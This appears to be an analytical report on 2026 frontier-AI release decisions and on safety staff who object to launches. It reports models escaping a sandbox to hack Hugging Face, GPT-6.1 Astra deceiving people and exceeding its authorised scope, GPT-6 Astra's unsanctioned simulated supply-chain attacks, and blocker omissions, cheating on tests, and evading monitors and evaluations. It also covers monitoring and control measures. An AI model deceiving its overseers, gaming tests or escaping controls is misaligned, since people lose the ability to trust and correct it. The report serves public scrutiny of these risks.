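Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in a February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic said that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe".

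Anthropic may be right that if only one developer stops, the others will keep training and the most careful company will lose its influence over research, customers and governments. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt mainly because competitors continue. Anthropic already had those competitors when it first made the promise in 2023. A company that accepts this argument will have the same reason to set the rule aside whenever the rule requires a pause.

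Before the revision, an evaluator who found the safeguards inadequate could have cited a commitment to stop. Now the evaluator may also have to persuade the company's leaders that stopping alone would do more good than harm, which depends on guesses about other companies. Pauses are still possible. Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models, but the company announced this as its own choice.

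### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required, and had therefore broken a new California law. OpenAI denied this.

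The disagreement is over when the framework requires protections against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. The table of requirements lists these protections under High cybersecurity for "large-scale internal deployment", without further conditions. But the description of the danger beside that entry refers to a model that also has "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that its rule applied only to models with both abilities, that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and that the wording was ambiguous.

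The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text of the requirement. OpenAI's reading better explains why the table includes autonomy, since a model that can't act for long by itself is less able to escape monitoring. The violation is only an allegation, and OpenAI may well have followed the rule as intended. Even so, the case illustrates a weakness in company-written policies. An evaluator who thought the safeguards were mandatory would have had to raise this with executives who could both interpret the rule and approve the launch.

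### What California and the European Union add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but a developer that breaks its published framework now risks a court case as well as bad publicity.

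SB 53 would have made the disputes of spring 2025 harder for the companies to win. It requires a report on a frontier model by the day of release, and it defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so a company can't avoid the report by choosing a different label. The law makes an exception when a company shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Google might have tried to use that exception for its experimental version of Gemini.

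The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for them to show that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is large enough to affect a launch decision.

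OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI must add protections before deploying the model. It must also document why it considers the risk of each model acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. Regulators may later read that document, and a safety employee can point this out to a reluctant executive.

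But OpenAI has named this newer document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California's law. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond legal requirements. Some of that framework's firmest rules are missing from the newer document, including the instruction to halt development of a Critical model until suitable safeguards exist. It is unclear whether California could enforce a promise that appears only in the older document. Companies also now have a reason to keep their legal commitments vague, since a precise promise is easier to break.

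Neither law stops a company from changing its own framework. OpenAI's procedure is to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. It could therefore loosen a requirement, release a model the following week, and explain the change after people had started using the model. Neither law requires a government to approve a model before launch, so the company still decides whether to release it.

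## What delayed, restricted or cancelled releases in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept models from customers because the models were very good at hacking, or deceived people and acted without permission. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in the spring. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August and released it with restrictions in September, then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. Test results mattered more in these decisions than in most earlier ones, but a real break-in also influenced OpenAI. The company gave far more detail about the delay than about the cancellation.

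### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable tool.

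Other customers waited about two months, until June, for a related but more restricted model, which Axios described as a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Some observers suspected a commercial reason for the restriction. Mythos was expensive to run and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might not have been able to serve the model to everyone even if it had wanted to. OpenAI had said it limited access to GPT-4 in 2023 because it was short of capacity.

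A shortage would explain why Anthropic gave few customers access, but not why it chose organisations that maintain critical software, or why the June version had stronger protections. The shortage and the finding about dangerous capabilities probably both played a part. But if Anthropic couldn't have sold much access anyway, it lost little revenue by holding the model back. The case is therefore decent evidence that such a finding can decide who gets a model, but poor evidence of how much revenue Anthropic would give up because of one.

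### How OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Two other OpenAI models escape a test environment and break into the AI company Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
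| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and announces limits on its use |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |

The July break-in happened while OpenAI was evaluating the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. The models got out of a closed environment and onto the internet. They picked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models around the same time, but in those cases people had given the models internet access, deliberately or by accident.

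Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI's testing procedure had included switching off the safeguards it applies to customers' use of its models. The company later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. That is somewhat reassuring about models on sale, but the incident, the most alarming event of the summer, happened before any launch review could have helped.

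In response, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. At a security conference in early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

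Astra had not been involved in the break-in, but OpenAI found a separate reason to slow down that same week. Over a few days, internal evaluations showed large improvements in Astra's coding and hacking. Based on these results and experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability under its Preparedness Framework. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

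Evaluators therefore had an unusually fast effect. As with Claude Opus 4 at Anthropic, it was enough that nobody could rule the danger out.

### What caused the training pause

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and have people attack them to find weaknesses, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back the larger runs for longer, but those were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back did not directly affect the September release.

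Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. It also noted that the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold. The pause may have been an application of that rule, though its timing casts some doubt on this explanation.

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its infrastructure. None of its posts from those weeks gives dates for the pause. If the pause began in July, OpenAI did not yet have the evaluation results that triggered the rule.

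The break-in most likely caused the training pause, while the evaluations led OpenAI to add controls on Astra and delay its release. The rule also mattered for the Astra decision, because it specified in advance what OpenAI had to do after a worrying result. Safety staff had presumably worried about escapes from test environments before July, but OpenAI tightened those environments only after models had escaped from one.

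One of the changes gave safety staff a new power to pause training or testing. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary during either, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt is therefore enough to stop the work, whereas safety staff who have doubts about a launch must persuade an executive to stop it. The rule covers what models do inside OpenAI and gives nobody the right to stop a release.

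### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's work on tasks with tools adds roughly 20% to the computing power that work uses. The proportion varies a lot between types of work, and it applies only to running models under monitoring, not to OpenAI's total computing power.

Monitoring is still a considerable expense for OpenAI, which had refused its Superalignment team's requests for more chips. It protects models that OpenAI is about to sell, which may make it easier to justify than research on future models. It would probably also count towards Sam Altman's looser version of the 20% pledge.

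At launch, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools, and acknowledged that this also had a "significant compute cost". The monitor could interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, and a developer's task would stop if the monitor flagged it. OpenAI accepted that its limits on hacking would also hinder some people trying to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

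### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

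OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI had therefore postponed the launch, narrowed access and added safeguards.

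The length of the delay is unknown. Astra was released only 27 days after the first announcement about its hacking ability, but OpenAI had not published a release date before then. The delay was about two or three weeks if the company had planned to launch in mid-August, but Astra may have come out almost on time if the plan was always September.

It is also hard to tell how much the extra weeks improved the model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, these compare a new model with an older one, not Astra before and after the delay. OpenAI credited Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, so staff could not have made all of the improvements in August. The delay more likely gave staff time to strengthen security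 around the model, widen monitoring and do more testing.

A few days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, its closest rival, Anthropic, argued in a 186-page report that a pause on Anthropic's most capable models was unnecessary if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI's decision to slow down differs from the launches of Bard and GPT-4o, which Google and OpenAI hurried because of competitors.

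OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. It had just admitted that its models had hacked another company, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also believed that Astra was better than Anthropic's best models. If so, it was unlikely to lose its lead by waiting a few weeks.

OpenAI may also have paused to keep its researchers from leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff influenced the decision through the threat of resigning as well as through their test results. But Freedman is an outsider, and he also said that how long such pauses last would depend partly on market pressure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather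 than aim for a fixed delay.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

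Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said it had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

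These faults are worse in combination. Suppose someone asks a model to update a spreadsheet, and it opens a colleague's email to find a missing number. If it reports this, the person can object and restrict its access. If it reports only that it has finished the spreadsheet, the person has no reason to look for a problem, and the model may do it again. The faults also matter more in a model designed to work longer on its own, because people check on it less often.

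OpenAI published no figures from either evaluation. Outsiders don't know how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was, what score would have been good enough, or whether OpenAI's leaders applied a fixed requirement or used their own judgement. The company explained the cancellation mainly through statements to the press, although it had published pages of results about the model it delayed.

The cancellation may have done OpenAI little commercial harm. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. It could skip one upgrade and still have a leading product. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been a smaller improvement than OpenAI had hoped, which would have made it easier to drop.

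Even so, the safety explanation is credible because it was unflattering to OpenAI. One day before its annual developer conference, the company admitted that it had built a deceptive model, as AFP pointed out in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company looking for an excuse would probably have blamed a technical problem or said nothing. However, OpenAI may not have chosen the timing, since a newspaper had the story first, and without that report the public might never have heard of GPT-6.1 Astra.

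After the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of it keeping that promise. When OpenAI released a ChatGPT model in August despite worse results on self-harm, it had reassuring results from trials with real users. It has reported no comparable evidence in favour of Astra. OpenAI may also treat a fault as more serious when a model can take actions, such as changing files or using other people's accounts, than when it can only give a bad answer.

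A company can keep using a model internally after cancelling its public release. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe both internally and when it ships models to users. The public explanation left unclear whether staff had used GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work before the cancellation or continued to use it afterwards.

### What British testers found in GPT-6 Astra

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published worrying results about the Astra model that customers already had. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, during hacking evaluations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

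GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations. In some, it created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Another AI system simulated every action and its results, so no real system was at risk.

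OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. Its staff took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 48% for Sol and again zero for Astra in what appears to be the same test, without explaining why Sol's figure differed.

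AISI also switched off the classifiers meant to block attacks, so the absence of safeguards doesn't explain the disagreement. But the scenarios were different. OpenAI built its test around an incident it already knew about and was working hard to prevent from happening again. Training may have made Astra more restrained in that kind of situation than in others. Astra may also have recognised AISI's environment as a simulation and behaved worse than it would have with real targets.

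In either case, OpenAI's description of Astra as the "most aligned model to date" was true only on some tests. OpenAI did have broader evidence for it. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Most customers' work is more like those tasks than like a hacking test, but a model this skilled could do the most damage in the rarer situations that resemble the hacking test.

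AISI tested the model before its public release and published the results 25 days after it. If OpenAI had the results by 3 September, it released the model despite them, presumably trusting its classifiers and monitoring to stop such attacks. If it didn't, the outside testing came too late to affect the launch, as METR's and Apollo's had with GPT-4o.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope. But GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale even though it did worse than its own predecessor on a closely related trait in AISI's tests. OpenAI's decisions may therefore depend heavily on which evaluations its safety staff choose to run and treat as decisive.

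### The release of GPT-6.2

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. If Astra replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. OpenAI has not described Astra as a repaired version of GPT-6.1, and may have been planning both models.

GPT-6.2's results were mixed on the traits that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests they had become better at staying within their authority. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

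OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" and gives it a section in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It resembles the failure to report honestly that helped to stop GPT-6.1. Someone who receives an analysis that looks finished needs to know if the model never found half of the data. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions, but the model itself still has the tendency.

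OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 for being less honest than GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6.2 was also worse than Astra on one form of honesty. GPT-6.2's omissions may have been much milder than GPT-6.1's deception and easier to correct, which could justify the decision. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-6.1's scores alongside those of the two released models, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or a lower one.

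GPT-6.2 Astra was also more dangerous in other respects. OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking and High for AI self-improvement, the risk that AI speeds up AI research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models, with safeguards off, had broken into a realistic company network whose designers had planted no weaknesses. The report covers what the models can do, not what they do unprompted, and it supports OpenAI's decision to treat both as Critical.

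The least encouraging trend was that newer models were harder to test reliably. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. It could also avoid detection when testers told it to do badly on purpose. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

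OpenAI saw much of this evasion only when it instructed the model to evade, so those cases are not evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra hides misbehaviour in ordinary use. But safety staff depend on tests to argue for a delay, and Astra failed its tests visibly. If a later model has the same faults and recognises the tests, staff may have no failed tests to cite.

### Whether to release stronger models at all

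By late November, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' next models should ever go on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release.

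A gap this large is plausible. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The people Mills spoke to said that similar advances in hacking and AI research had made the models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests.

They gave two technical reasons for their concern. First, reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to cheat, which can include getting round safety restrictions. Second, the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

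The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to offer them to outsiders only through particular products, such as those for science or business. A more radical group wanted to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with the danger, and people who knew the models well feared that leaders would choose profit over safety.

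If a company keeps a model internal, criminals can't buy access to it, and the company can watch every use and shut the model down quickly. That would largely address the worry that attackers would use Mythos to find flaws before defenders repaired them.

Holding back a release does much less about a model that acts against its developers' wishes. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and one of them was unreleased. An internal model may have more access and fewer safeguards than the version customers would get. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited its delay in pretraining one model while it improved security.

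Internal use would also widen the gap between the models companies have and those outsiders can examine. Public release lets thousands of outsiders find faults, as ChatGPT's users did within days when GPT-4o became too flattering. If a model were used only internally, almost all of that checking would fall to safety staff and the few assessors the companies let in.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but did not address whether some models should never be released. Altman went a little further, publicly praising his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

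The sources were anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But there were many sources, at two competing companies, and some of their accounts match results that OpenAI had published about its own models. Neither company denied that the debate was happening.

Anthropic's pause on general releases, which became public six days after Mills's article, meets part of what the worried employees wanted. The pause alone does not stop the company from training stronger models or using them.

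## What happens to safety staff who object?

Safety staff who object to a launch can argue inside the company, refuse to sign off, go to the board or a regulator, speak publicly, or resign. Some who did so lost their jobs, and one was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth. The employees who told Mills that their companies' next models might be too dangerous to sell therefore had reason to speak anonymously.

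### Objecting without leaving

Staff who object internally risk the least and have the best record of getting changes made. Meta banned romances with underage characters after staff pressed for it, and OpenAI's preparedness team secured a fallback version of GPT-4o in case the team's tests went badly. Both groups asked for something much narrower than stopping a launch. Even objecting internally can be risky, if Kim is right that xAI fired him three days after he briefed Musk.

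Safety staff can withhold approval for a release only if the company requires it. Anthropic's written policy requires approval from its Responsible Scaling Officer, but most safety staff at other companies have no such role. The two Google reviewers who recommended against releasing Bard came closest to withholding approval, but their director reportedly deleted the recommendation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also said the company had cited the memo as a reason for firing him rather than warning him. OpenAI denied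 that the memo led to his dismissal.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment agreements, which they said could discourage staff from reporting problems to the government. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports. The complaint was about employees' right to report problems, so it would not have changed a model release even if it had fully succeeded.

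### The 2024 resignations and OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, Jan Leike in May and Miles Brundage in October. Leike complained partly about computing power, but also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

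Brundage left on friendlier terms. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company. His reason overlaps with a complaint from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. Kokotajlo said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. None of the three presented his departure as a protest against a particular launch.

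Kokotajlo's departure exposed how OpenAI kept former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

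Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the threat, some of which he had signed. This doesn't prove that he knew about the clause, because executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

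This is the clearest success any objector has had at OpenAI, and it took about a week. The company could concede quickly because the change cost it little money and delayed no product. Almost no one defended the old terms either, whereas an executive who rejects a request for more testing can usually say the risk is small.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

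- not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were legal. Their fourth request, to let employees share confidential information with the public after exhausting internal channels, is the most contentious. A company can't easily let each employee decide when its secrets should become public, but without some exception, these employees can give the public only vague warnings.

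Vague warnings from safety staff are common. When Steven Adler announced his departure from OpenAI, he called the race to build very advanced AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). His later criticism, that OpenAI had dropped its requirement to test fine-tuned models, was far more useful to outsiders because it named a test and a document they could check.

### Resignations in 2026

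In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). The same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left over the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. CNN (2026) reported that she had "deep reservations" about the plan and warned that it could lead to users being manipulated. OpenAI went ahead with the advertising.

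Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, described a surge of public attention. It also reported that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered the current models low-risk. Coxon's concern about the future was therefore similar to that of Hubinger, who had stayed, and they differed more over whether the company was behaving responsibly.

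David Robinson had been much more directly involved in launches. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models. On 3 October he explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

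Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow with the models' abilities. His main example was the Hugging Face break-in. He added, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026), that OpenAI's controls failed again after the company tightened them. A model in training got around its limits on internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, which OpenAI had designed it to do.

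He also quoted Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano believed there was a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, a company can't count on learning from its mistakes, because it may not survive the first serious one.

A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control in finance. He also thought researchers needed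 a new science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models, because they had no full definition of the goal and models might already recognise when they were being tested.

Robinson's argument is stronger for some failures than for others. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so trial and error limited the damage, although users were the test subjects. Trial and error works far less well when a model breaks into another company or criminals download its weights. Practices from nuclear power would probably help most with containment, since a nuclear engineer would know how to build an alarm that stops the machine without waiting for a person. They would help less in deciding whether a model is safe to release, because nuclear engineers understand how reactors fail, and by Robinson's own account nobody understands misaligned models that well.

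OpenAI responded that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which supports that reply. But one cancellation doesn't refute a complaint about culture, and Robinson had watched many more launches than outsiders had.

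Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, were more hostile. Some said Robinson had found his conscience after making his money, and others suspected a stunt to promote OpenAI's planned share sale. People who resign with criticism should probably disclose their holdings. But wealth mostly affects who can afford to speak, and OpenAI had itself reported the second control failure he described.

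The published accounts of the essay don't mention him asking OpenAI to postpone any of the 12 launches. His job leading the reports gave him detailed knowledge of each launch but no formal say over it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days before Robinson's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A later version of the Journal's article named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). TechCrunch covered both events and reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

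OpenAI said its investigation found that three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", "breaking the trust essential to our work". It did not say what the information was or who received it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the matter involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, and all three had often posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

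The researchers dispute this explanation and say OpenAI penalised them for putting safety first, as Pandey (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers Over 'Breach Of Trust'*. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that by 9 October they had accused the company of placing corporate interests above safety, and OpenAI had defended the dismissals.

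Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. But he said that whether such a damaging step was justified depended heavily on the type of information, which was not known. Details of how to build or steal a model would justify the step much more easily than an unflattering test result that an evaluator needed.

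Whatever the three did, their dismissals probably make former colleagues more careful about what they tell outsiders, including evaluators who depend on staff to tell them which tests to run and which results look odd. About six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced formal agreements with four embedded assessors. These agreements give staff an approved way to share some of what they know, but OpenAI sets the scope.

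### The dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to age-verified adults starting in December. OpenAI then delayed this "adult mode" to early 2026 while it worked on estimating users' ages.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed the plan. According to the Wall Street Journal, she worried that it would harm users and that OpenAI could not reliably keep the content away from teenagers. The company dismissed her in January 2026. OpenAI said it did so because she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to a summary on the radio station KFGO's website. The company also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

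The executive's opposition to the product didn't protect her from being removed, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the reason, because personnel complaints are confidential. An executive can oppose a product and also mistreat a colleague, and a company that wanted to remove a critic could use a complaint it would otherwise have handled with a warning.

In March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying it wanted to work on improvements that mattered to more users. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns. This was roughly what Beiermeister had wanted, and it came about two months after she lost her job.

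### What the law protects

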